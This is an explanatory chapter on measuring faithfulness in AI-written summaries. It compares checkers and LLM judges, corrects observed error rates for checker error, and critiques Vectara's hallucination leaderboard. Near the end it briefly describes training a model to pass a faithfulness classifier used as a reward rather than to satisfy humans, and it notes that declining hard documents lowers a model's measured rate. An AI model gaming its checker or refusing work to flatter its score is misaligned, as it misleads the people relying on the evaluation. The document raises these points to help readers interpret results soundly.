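An LLM judge needs an instruction but no special training. The instruction can ask it to go through a list of claims, reason step by step, or answer at once. Besides the effects of length and order described earlier, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) lists a preference for their own writing among the known faults of LLM judges.

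*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers and judges on four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. Many of the researchers worked at Vectara. AggreFact's summaries came from older systems such as BART and T5, RAGTruth's came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and TofuEval's were of meetings. From FaithBench, they used only the summaries that annotators had labelled consistent or unwanted, leaving out the borderline ones.

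The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The first five columns of figures are for checking each summary as a whole, and the last column gives the average for checking one claim at a time.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average | Average, by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
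| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 | 72.1 |

(The last three are LLM judges, which reasoned step by step about whole summaries and used a different instruction for claims.)

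No checker averaged more than 77.4% under any instruction. A checker at that level with equal sensitivity and specificity would miss more than one in five inconsistent summaries and flag more than one in five sound ones. The larger MiniCheck came within four points of GPT-4o, so an organisation that can't send its documents to an outside company loses fairly little accuracy by running its own checker.

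The best result on FaithBench was 68.8%, by o3-mini with a different instruction. Part of the drop comes from how Bao and colleagues picked the articles. They looked for summaries on which five checkers, including HHEM and GPT-4o, disagreed. Whenever two checkers disagree, exactly one is right, so their accuracy on those cases averages 50%, however good they are elsewhere. But MiniCheck and o3-mini, which were not used in the selection, also did badly, so the summaries themselves must be difficult to check.

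### One claim at a time

Splitting a summary into claims makes a single error harder to overlook, but it also gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 3% of sound claims, and a summary fails if any claim is flagged. A sound summary with ten claims will then pass only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

This trade-off may explain the mixed results. Splitting helped the three smallest checkers in the table and slightly hurt the others. On FaithBench, it raised the scores of all four specialised checkers, HHEM's by as much as 14 points. The LLM judges did better on average with whole summaries, but their instructions also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

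Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, had GPT-4.1 split the claims in a large collection before ten checkers judged them. No checker's average score moved by more than half a point. Many of the items were already single sentences, so splitting could help little.

Checking a summary piece by piece helps more when the summary is longer. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a system that puts each part of a claim to two or three models and combines their answers. On CNN articles with summaries of several sentences, it caught 33 of 57 inconsistent summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Of the 15 verdicts the system corrected, eight depended on reading one sentence at a time. On claims from Wikipedia, however, the stricter system passed only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the component model.

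### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge, gives an LLM judge worked examples. To evaluate one of the ten summaries of a FaithBench article, the judge receives the article and the other nine summaries, with the passages annotators marked, the labels they gave, and the parts of the source they referred to.

These are the balanced accuracies on FaithBench. The first column of figures is each model's best result under any of the three ordinary instructions.

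| Judge | Best without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| o3-mini | 68.8 | 84.0 |

Giving the judge more examples mostly helped it catch more inconsistent summaries, though it also wrongly flagged slightly more sound ones. Letting several models vote did not beat o3-mini alone. In a second test, which counted the benign and questionable summaries as inconsistent, o3-mini scored 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without.

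FaithJudge's 84.0% applies only to articles that people have already annotated. If one model confused two people with similar names in an article, others probably did too, and the judge can use the annotations to look for that mistake. A new contract or transcript has no such annotations, so the results obtained without them are a better guide to how a checker would perform there.

The choice of judge can still more than double the share of a model's responses that are flagged. Tamber and colleagues had three judges apply FaithJudge to the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 responses, o3-mini flagged 52, and Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31. Gemini was also lenient with the other models, and flagged even fewer of o3-mini's responses than of its own. The three judges nevertheless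 ranked the models in almost the same order.

### The checkers of 2026

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, the main public ranking of checkers, uses 11 collections of labelled claims, several of them from summaries. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it tests whether a document logically supports a statement. In November 2026, five "decision models" held the top places, with balanced accuracies from 78.5% to 79.5%. These models assign a probability to each answer in a fixed set and write no text.

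Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, reported a score of 79.5% for their system on all 29,320 test claims. The margin of error is about one point either way, so the system is level with the best decision model. Older documents and labels are public, and any of these models may have been trained on them.

Checkers with similar overall scores can make very different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson measured GauntletScore and its three component models on a sample of 2,992 claims. They treat "supported" as the positive result, so the columns here are converted to the terms used above.

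| System | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77.5 | 82.5 | 80.0 |
| Decision model A | 67.8 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 66.6 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| General-purpose model C | 79.5 | 79.7 | 79.6 |

The checkers' accuracy also depends on the material. On the full test, decision model A caught 84% of the unsupported claims in one collection of chatbot answers but only 37% of the inconsistent summaries of CNN articles. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81% on documents under 200 words and 77% on those of 800 words or more.

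Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter checker, to explain its verdicts. They tested it on a cleaned version of the same 11 collections and one more. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two verdicts and averages the results, so their scores aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies above. FaithLens scored 86.4, GPT-5.2 86.1, o3 82.1, MiniCheck 80.7 and AlignScore 75.6. Running FaithLens on 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents, compared with about 15 dollars for GPT-5.2.

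### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which also contain errors. Si and colleagues used cleaned data because earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the examples in the original collections were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. With 6.6% of labels wrong, even a perfect checker would appear wrong on about one example in fifteen.

The errors may also favour lenient checkers. Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to pass a summary when most of its sentences are sound. Among the summaries that people had passed, all five of the team's language models flagged at least one sentence in 2% of those for CNN articles and in 40% of the other multi-sentence summaries in LLM-AggreFact. Most of the flags that a reviewer checked were correct, so a checker often loses a point for catching a faulty sentence in a passed summary and gains one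 for missing it. A strict checker's true specificity may therefore be higher than its published figure.

### How checker error distorts a rate

If 50 of 1,000 summaries are inconsistent, a checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would flag 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 consistent ones. The share of summaries flagged would be 13.5%, although the true rate of inconsistency is 5%, and about seven in ten of the flagged summaries would be consistent.

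In general,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With the same checker, different true rates give these results:

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 45.0% |

A checker's mistakes make low error rates look too high, because there are so many consistent summaries to flag wrongly, and make high error rates look too low. They also shrink the differences between models. A model that errs in 10% of its summaries can appear only one and a half times as bad as one that errs in 2%, though it errs five times as often.

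When few claims are wrong, a checker's specificity affects the reported error rate far more than its sensitivity does. If the averages in the GauntletScore table held for a set of claims with a true error rate of 5%, decision model A would flag about 13% of the claims and model C about 23%, even though their balanced accuracy is nearly equal. Two leaderboards that use different checkers can therefore publish very different error rates for the same summaries.

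Someone who knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 5%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the checker does better than chance. Otherwise, the denominator is zero or negative.

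### Where the correction breaks down

In Tamber and colleagues' test, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 81.3% and its specificity 86.7%. Suppose it then flagged 6.26% of another model's summaries. The corrected rate would be

(0.0626 + 0.867 − 1) / (0.813 + 0.867 − 1) = −10.4%

A negative rate is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong for this case. A checker with 86.7% specificity flags 13.3% of consistent summaries, so it should almost never report a lower rate, even for a perfect model. But FaithJudge flagged only one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 139 answers to questions about supplied passages, so its specificity on that material must be far above 86.7%.

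The likely reason is that FaithBench consists of hard cases, so checkers wrongly flag its consistent summaries more often than ordinary ones. A checker's sensitivity and specificity depend on the material, so the figures used for a correction must come from documents and summaries like those being measured.

The error figures used to correct a checker's scores may need to come from the same summarising model that is being checked. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error figures widened that gap to 33 points, and the margin of error excluded the true difference.

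Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction divides by a number called Youden's J, which was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The lower J is, the more the correction magnifies any error in the figures. A balanced accuracy of 77.4% corresponds to a J of 0.55, which nearly doubles every error, and 68.8% corresponds to a J of 0.38. Fiedler advises publishing J with its margin of error and weakening the conclusion when J is low. These were exam answers, but a judge could also be worse at spotting one summariser's style of error than another's.

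A reported error rate of zero is no more reliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, describes a batch in which the judge found no errors. Without human labels, that result can't set an upper limit on the true rate, because a checker that misses every error would also report zero. The study adds that the checker's error figures and the rate being corrected must use the same unit. For example, sensitivity measured on single claims can't correct a rate for whole summaries.

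### Sampling error

Even a perfect checker measures only a sample. For an observed rate *p* among *n* summaries, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

At a rate of 8.7%, this gives:

| Summaries checked | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.5 points |
| 500 | ±2.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.7 points |
| 7,700 | ±0.6 points |

With 100 summaries, a measured error rate of 8.7% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%, so a difference of a few points between two models is very weak evidence that one is more accurate. If a check of 100 summaries finds no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is misleading because the true rate could still be about 3%.

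A larger sample doesn't correct a checker's bias. With 7,700 summaries, the checker in the earlier example would give an error rate of 13.5%, with a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. The true rate of 5% is far outside that margin.

The correction adds uncertainty as well, because someone has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of hand-labelled summaries. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that includes both sources. Write *r* for the corrected rate, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of inconsistent and consistent summaries in the hand-labelled set. Leaving out small adjustments, the margin is

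1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ ) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose the checker flags 13.5% of 2,000 summaries, and its error rates were estimated from 50 inconsistent and 250 consistent summaries. The corrected rate of inconsistency is 5%, give or take 5.5 points. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the checker's specificity. Checking 300 random summaries by hand instead would give a margin of 2.5 points.

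Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected checker gives a better estimate than using the same labels for a plain hand check. By their formula, if the true rate is 5%, a checker with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 96% on both, and none of the checkers above comes close. When they tested seven LLM judges on people's preferences between chatbots, none was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

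### Measuring one's own system

A checker can still save work if the hand-labelled summaries come from the batch whose error rate people want to measure. The checker sorts the batch into a more suspicious group and a less suspicious one, and people label some summaries from each group to estimate how many are wrong.

1. Decide what counts as an inconsistency, including whether true background does, and whether the rate is for claims, sentences or summaries.
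2. Draw a random sample of real documents and the summaries that the system wrote for them. Include the long and messy documents.
3. Run one fixed version of a checker over the whole sample.
4. Pick summaries at random from those it flagged and, separately, from those it passed. Mix them together and hide the verdicts.
5. Have two people check each one by hand, in the way described earlier.
6. Multiply each group's share of inconsistent summaries by the group's share of the sample, and add the results.

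For instance, the checker flags 270 of 2,000 summaries. People label 100 of the flagged summaries and find 30 inconsistent. They label 200 of the passed ones and find 2. The estimate is

0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.01 = 4.9%

The margin of error is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for 300 labels without a checker. The estimate can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on published accuracy figures.

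People need to label the passed summaries as carefully as the flagged ones, because labelling only the flagged ones would leave out every error the checker missed. If people had found 4 errors among the 200 passed summaries instead of 2, the estimate would have risen to 5.8%.

Several summaries of one document tend to share its difficulties, so they give less information about the error rate than summaries of the same number of separate documents. A common remedy is to draw whole documents at random from the sample, with repeats, recalculate the rate thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers in this way when it used GPT-5.4 to find matching comments in reviews of scientific papers. On 164 hand-labelled pairs of comments, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 matches (its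 sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 non-matches (its specificity), and the study also redrew these two rates in every round.

The labels need renewing when the summarising model, the checker or the kind of document changes. Lee and colleagues show that an estimate built on each group's share of errors becomes biased if the labels come from a batch with a different true rate, and a better or worse summarising model would change that rate.

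## Reading Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara has published a leaderboard of summarisation errors since 2023. The company gives many models the same documents, runs its own checker, HHEM, over the summaries, and ranks the models by the percentage of their summaries that fail. Each model's percentage depends heavily on the documents, the checker and how often the model declined to answer.

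### How the test works

Vectara introduced the current version in November 2025. The procedure has three steps:

1. A program sends the model each document with a fixed prompt.
2. HHEM compares the summary with the document and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as an inconsistency.
3. The inconsistency rate is the number of summaries that score below 0.5, divided by the number of documents that the model summarised.

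In the prompt, Vectara asks for a concise, factual summary that keeps the tone of the passage and never exceeds 20% of its length. The model must use only the passage, with the added instructions "Do not infer" and "Do not use your internal knowledge". If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying that it can't summarise the text.

The ban on inference in Vectara's prompt is stricter than most definitions of faithfulness. Under it, a model shouldn't even calculate George Harrison's age from two dates, an inference Rashkin and colleagues would allow. But HHEM receives only the document and the summary, not the prompt, so an inferred age counts as an error only if HHEM has learned to classify such inferences as unsupported.

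HHEM doesn't enforce the length limit either. The Bergen news item has 83 words, so its summary can have at most 16. Summary A, the faithful one, has 27, but HHEM should still pass it.

Each summary passes or fails as a whole, so a score of 0.49 counts the same as a score of 0.02, and an invented adjective can count the same as a reversed verdict. A rate of 8.7% means HHEM failed about one summary in eleven. The share of individual claims that are unsupported could still be below 1%.

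### From short news stories to technical manuals

The old test used about 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/DailyMail. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed hallucination rates from 0.6% for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B to 29.9% for Falcon-7B-Instruct. The rate was 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for both Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini.

At that level, each of the leaders had only about six to eight failed summaries. The margin of error was roughly half a percentage point, and twelve models had rates between 0.6% and 1.3%, so their order meant very little. Vectara cited this crowding at the top as one reason it replaced the test.

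The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Vectara classifies 3,792 as low-complexity and 3,939 as high-complexity. It gives a news feature by someone who has panic attacks as an example of low complexity, and a passage from a chip manual on how the state of certain pins at reset determines the order in which the chip tries to start up as an example of high complexity.

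Rates were generally much higher on the new set, but they didn't rise evenly:

| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | Over 10% |

Vectara attributes the rise to a fresh, larger dataset of longer, more challenging documents. A larger dataset makes the rate more precise but wouldn't raise it by itself. Longer and harder documents very plausibly would, but the prompt also changed, as did the checker, from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3.

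A more sensitive checker finds more errors in the same summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.3 with HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of its predecessor. On news summaries from the RAGTruth collection, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the inconsistent ones at every document length tested, while the free version never caught more than 37.7%. The old board used the commercial HHEM-2.1, which may have been better than the free version, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from the checker. Vectara could find out by running HHEM-2.3 on the old summaries.

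### Length, complexity and subject

Vectara sorted the new articles into ten groups by length and found that inconsistency rates generally rose from the shortest group to the longest. One likely reason is that longer documents contain more details for a model to confuse. Another is that the 20% limit allows longer summaries for longer documents, and these contain more claims that could be wrong.

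The available evidence is against another possible explanation for the trend, that the checker behaves differently on long documents. Vectara tested HHEM-2.3 on summaries of meeting transcripts, split into two groups at 4,608 characters. Its sensitivity was 58.6% on the shorter transcripts and 73.2% on the longer ones. The balanced accuracies imply that its specificity also rose, from 97.2% to 98.8%. If 10% of summaries were inconsistent in both groups, the checker would flag about 8.3% for the shorter transcripts and 8.4% for the longer ones, because it would catch more errors but raise fewer false alarms for the longer ones. This is weak evidence about articles near the upper limit, which are many times longer than 4,608 characters.

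Rates were also consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, so a model's overall rate depends on the mix of documents. This leaderboard uses about half of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails on 6% of simple articles and 11.3% of complex ones. Its overall rate on an even split would be 8.7%. The same model would fail on 6.5% of documents at an office where nine in ten are simple, and on 11.3% at an engineering firm that summarises only complex manuals.

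Vectara also found that some subjects were harder to summarise accurately than others. The pattern was broadly similar across models, although some models departed from it. A hospital or law firm would learn more from the results for its own subject than from the overall ranking.

### The rates in October 2026

These are some of the rates on the board of 22 October 2026, as transcribed by an outside site that collects benchmark results:

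| Model | Inconsistency rate | About one summary in |
|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 1.8% | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3.1% | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.2% | 24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.7% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.9% | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% | 8 |

The leaderboard uses more than 7,700 documents, so the margin of error is under one percentage point for any model that answered most of them. Most of these differences are therefore too large to be due to chance in which documents were chosen. They could still be due to a systematic fault in the checker, if it wrongly flags one model's style more often than another's.

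The lowest rate, 1.8%, is close to the limit of what HHEM can measure. Among the meeting summaries, HHEM-2.3 wrongly flagged 2.8% of sound summaries of shorter transcripts and 1.2% of sound summaries of longer ones. If it wrongly flags summaries as often on the leaderboard, most of those counted in the 1.8% could be sound.

The strongest general-purpose models do not rank highest. GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, has a hallucination rate little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's. But small size is not an advantage in itself. On the old set, Qwen2.5-0.5B failed on 25.2% of documents and Llama-3.2-1B on 20.7%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort failed on 1.4%, compared with 4.7% for GPT-5 nano. The pattern to explain is only that, on the new set, some recent small models beat large ones that reason before they write.

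### Why many reasoning models scored above 10%

In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10%, and Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. All of these models write out reasoning before they answer, but that isn't enough to show that reasoning makes summaries less faithful.

The old leaderboard allows a partial test because it listed several models in versions with more and less reasoning. Lengths are average word counts.

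| Less reasoning | Rate | Length | More reasoning | Rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 88 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 68 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 202 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 78 | o1 | 2.4% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 1.3% | 60 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 98 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5% | 100 |
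| o4-mini, low effort | 6.8% | 82 | o4-mini, high effort | 5.1% | 79 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | 84 | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% | 96 |

In the first four rows, the developers had trained separate models for reasoning, and the reasoning model did worse every time, though only slightly in two cases. Each of the last three rows compares the same model with more and less reasoning, and more reasoning either helped or made almost no difference. This suggests that some reasoning models do worse mainly because of how developers trained them, and less because they reason before writing a summary. However, there are few pairs, and all the documents were short.

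Vectara examined DeepSeek-R1 most closely. In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, the company added R1's reasoning about each document to the prompt for V3, the non-reasoning model, and had V3 write the summary. If R1's reasoning contained the errors, V3 should have repeated some of them, but its hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When the researchers just told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

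R1's extra errors therefore seem to arise when it writes the summary, or at least V3 didn't copy them from the reasoning. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025), Vectara's Ofer Mendelevitch likewise blamed R1's fine-tuning (its later training) rather than reasoning itself. Rewarding only the answer, which Nie and colleagues tested, is one way such training could do harm, but nobody has shown that this happened to R1.

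#### Harmless additions

Vectara's explanation is that R1 "overhelps" by adding background that the source lacks. Given a two-sentence text about *Weekly Idol*, R1 called the programme a South Korean show. Given a police report about plants in "an elaborate grow house", it wrote that the plants were cannabis. Both additions are reasonable, but neither was in the text R1 was summarising.

To test the explanation, Vectara randomly picked 50 documents for which HHEM had passed one model's summary and failed the other's. Five people then labelled the summaries, using FaithBench's "benign" label for harmless inconsistencies.

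| Model | Inconsistent summaries, out of 50 | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more inconsistent summaries than V3, but 26 of those were benign, so the two models produced almost the same number of summaries with errors that a reader would mind.

The sample can't give an overall rate for either model because it includes only documents where HHEM passed one model's summary and failed the other's. Given the two models' rates, R1's summary must have been the one that failed in more than three-quarters of these cases. Choosing documents this way should have made R1 look worse on every kind of error, but it had only one more harmful error than V3.

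LLM judges also found a much smaller gap. In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, the company graded the same summaries with HHEM and with pairs of LLM judges, following a method from Google. These are the inconsistency rates in per cent:

| Graded by | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
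| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89 | 2.69 | 1.39 | 1.89 |

R1 trails V3 by more than ten points on HHEM's count but by just over one point on the judges'. The judges also reverse HHEM's order for o1 and GPT-4o, although a difference of half a point is only about five summaries. The judges plausibly differ from HHEM because they don't flag benign additions. When Vectara asked a judge simply whether each of R1's 50 labelled summaries contained a hallucination, it agreed with the human labels only 14% of the time. When told to check each summary sentence by sentence, it agreed 78% of the time.

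#### Longer summaries

Length can't explain R1's result, because its summaries were 11 words shorter than V3's on average. It could explain part of QwQ's, because QwQ's summaries were about three times as long as Qwen2.5-32B's. If each stretch of 68 words carries a 3.0% risk of an error, a 202-word summary has a risk of about 8.6%. QwQ's rate was 16.1%, so length might account for a little under half of the difference between it and Qwen2.5-32B.

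The May 2025 version of R1 is also evidence against a simple effect of length. Its summaries averaged 139 words, nearly twice as long as the original R1's, but its hallucination rate was 7.7%, about half the original's.

#### The new set

Added background is therefore the best-supported explanation for R1's rate on short documents. It may also explain the high rates on the new set and help explain why some small models do well there, since they have less background knowledge to add. Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that broadly pretrained models made more true additions, which is consistent with this explanation.

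But Vectara's launch post for the new set describes no hand labelling of this kind. A long chip manual contains many registers and conditions that a model could misread, and a large model might misread more of them because it condenses and rewords more. To tell the explanations apart, people would have to label a few hundred failed summaries by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 nano as contradictions, harmful additions or benign additions.

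Reasoning models can avoid high hallucination rates. By October 2026, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were all below 10% on the new set. Gemini 4 Argon, at 12.1%, was not much better than Gemini 3 Pro.

### Answer rate, summary length and copying

Besides the inconsistency rate, the leaderboard lists each model's answer rate and average summary length. Both can change how a reader should interpret the ranking.

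A refusal doesn't count as an error, so a model can improve its rate by declining the documents it would get wrong. One model on the new set has an inconsistency rate of 4.3% but summarised only 62.7% of the documents, leaving out nearly 2,900. If it had summarised those too and been inconsistent on 16% of them, its rate over the whole set would be 8.7%, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Someone who needs every document summarised would also need another way to handle the more than a third that this model left out.

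Some refusals have causes other than the difficulty of the document. On the old set, certain words triggered some models' content filters even though none of the documents was illicit. The new prompt also includes an instruction to decline if the text is insufficient, so a refusal is sometimes the right response. Vectara limited its chart of the 25 best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time, and readers can apply the same cut-off.

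According to its description, the old board took a stricter approach and compared models only on the 831 documents that all of them had summarised. At least some of the published rates don't fit that description. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives o3-mini's rate as 0.795%, which matches 8 failures in 1,006 summaries but no whole number of failures in 831.

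Summary length can also change which model looks better. On the old set, Claude 4 Sonnet failed on 4.5% of documents with summaries averaging 116 words, and Gemma 3 27B failed on 3.0% with summaries averaging 62.5 words, so Gemma ranks higher. Per 100 words, however, Claude's rate is about 3.9% and Gemma's about 4.8%, so Claude failed less often for the amount it wrote. The rate for whole summaries is more useful to a reader who wants two sentences about each document, while a rate that accounts for length is more useful to one who wants a full briefing.

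Short summaries can still misstate their sources. Flan-T5-large's summaries averaged only 21 words, yet it misstated 18.3% of the old documents. The leaderboard also doesn't measure what a summary leaves out, so a model can score well by including only a few easy facts.

A model can also score well by copying. *Hallucination Leaderboard*, an article in the newsletter ThePrompt, objected that a model could copy parts of the source and never make a mistake. BanditSum, one of the models evaluated in SummEval, came close to that. The 20% limit stops a model from returning the whole document, but not from returning its opening paragraphs.

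In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak and colleagues (2022) proposed a fairer comparison. They trained control models that copy from the source to different degrees and plotted how faithful each one was. A new system counts as an improvement only if it is more faithful than a control that copies equally often. Several methods that had seemed to improve faithfulness didn't consistently meet this standard, so part of their apparent gain came from copying more.

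Vectara's leaderboard doesn't show how much of each summary is copied from the source. A user can roughly check this by counting how many of a summary's four-word sequences also appear in the source. If one of two models has a lower inconsistency rate but also copies far more, its rate doesn't show that it will be accurate when it has to reword or combine information.

### A private dataset and a commercial checker

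Vectara keeps the new documents private so that developers can't fit their models to them, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a page about the project by the software agency DEV.co. This is useful because the old documents were public and came mainly from a well-known collection, but it also means outsiders can't read the failed summaries and decide whether they agree with HHEM's scores.

The leaderboard's rates therefore depend on one checker, HHEM. If HHEM performed as it did on the meeting summaries, the usual correction would turn an observed 8.7% into a true rate between 10% and 11%. No one outside Vectara can determine whether it performs that way on chip manuals and legal texts. The downloadable version, HHEM-2.1-Open, is older and weaker than the one used for the leaderboard, so it won't reproduce the leaderboard's results.

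A developer could also train a model to pass the checker without seeing the documents. Roit and colleagues' model learned to pass its classifier far more often than it satisfied human raters, and a developer could use an openly available relative of HHEM as a similar reward. There is no evidence that any model on the board was trained this way, but a very low rate from a little-known model is worth checking by hand before anyone relies on it.

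Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a product that corrects inconsistencies, and it recommends both in its launch post for the new set. Its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the old board with a rate of 0.9%. This doesn't mean the rates are wrong, and Vectara has published enough about R1 for readers to question the headline figure. But its claims for HHEM need careful reading.

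Vectara recommends HHEM over LLM judges partly because HHEM matched the human labels on 88% of R1's 50 summaries. But the annotators had labelled 46 of those summaries inconsistent, so a checker that marked them all inconsistent would have matched 92% of the labels. On V3's summaries, where the labels were more mixed, HHEM matched 70% of them and the LLM judges matched between 62% and 67%.

### FaithJudge's rates

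Vectara also runs a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, the LLM judge that works from human-annotated examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates for 12 models, nine of which appear here beside their rates on the old HHEM board. The model versions may not match exactly, and the two Gemini models' HHEM rates are for preview versions.

| Model | FaithJudge | HHEM, old set |
|---|---|---|
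| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.26% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 9.78% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.94% | 2.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.52% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.85% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.05% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.44% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.74% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o's rate is more than ten times as high under FaithJudge. The two tests measure different things. Tamber and colleagues included question answering and descriptions written from data as well as summaries, and their FaithBench articles were ones on which automatic checkers had already disagreed. FaithJudge's rates therefore shouldn't serve as estimates for ordinary summarisation. They are also less precise than the new board's, because with 511 responses per model the margin of error is about two percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and three for GPT-4o.

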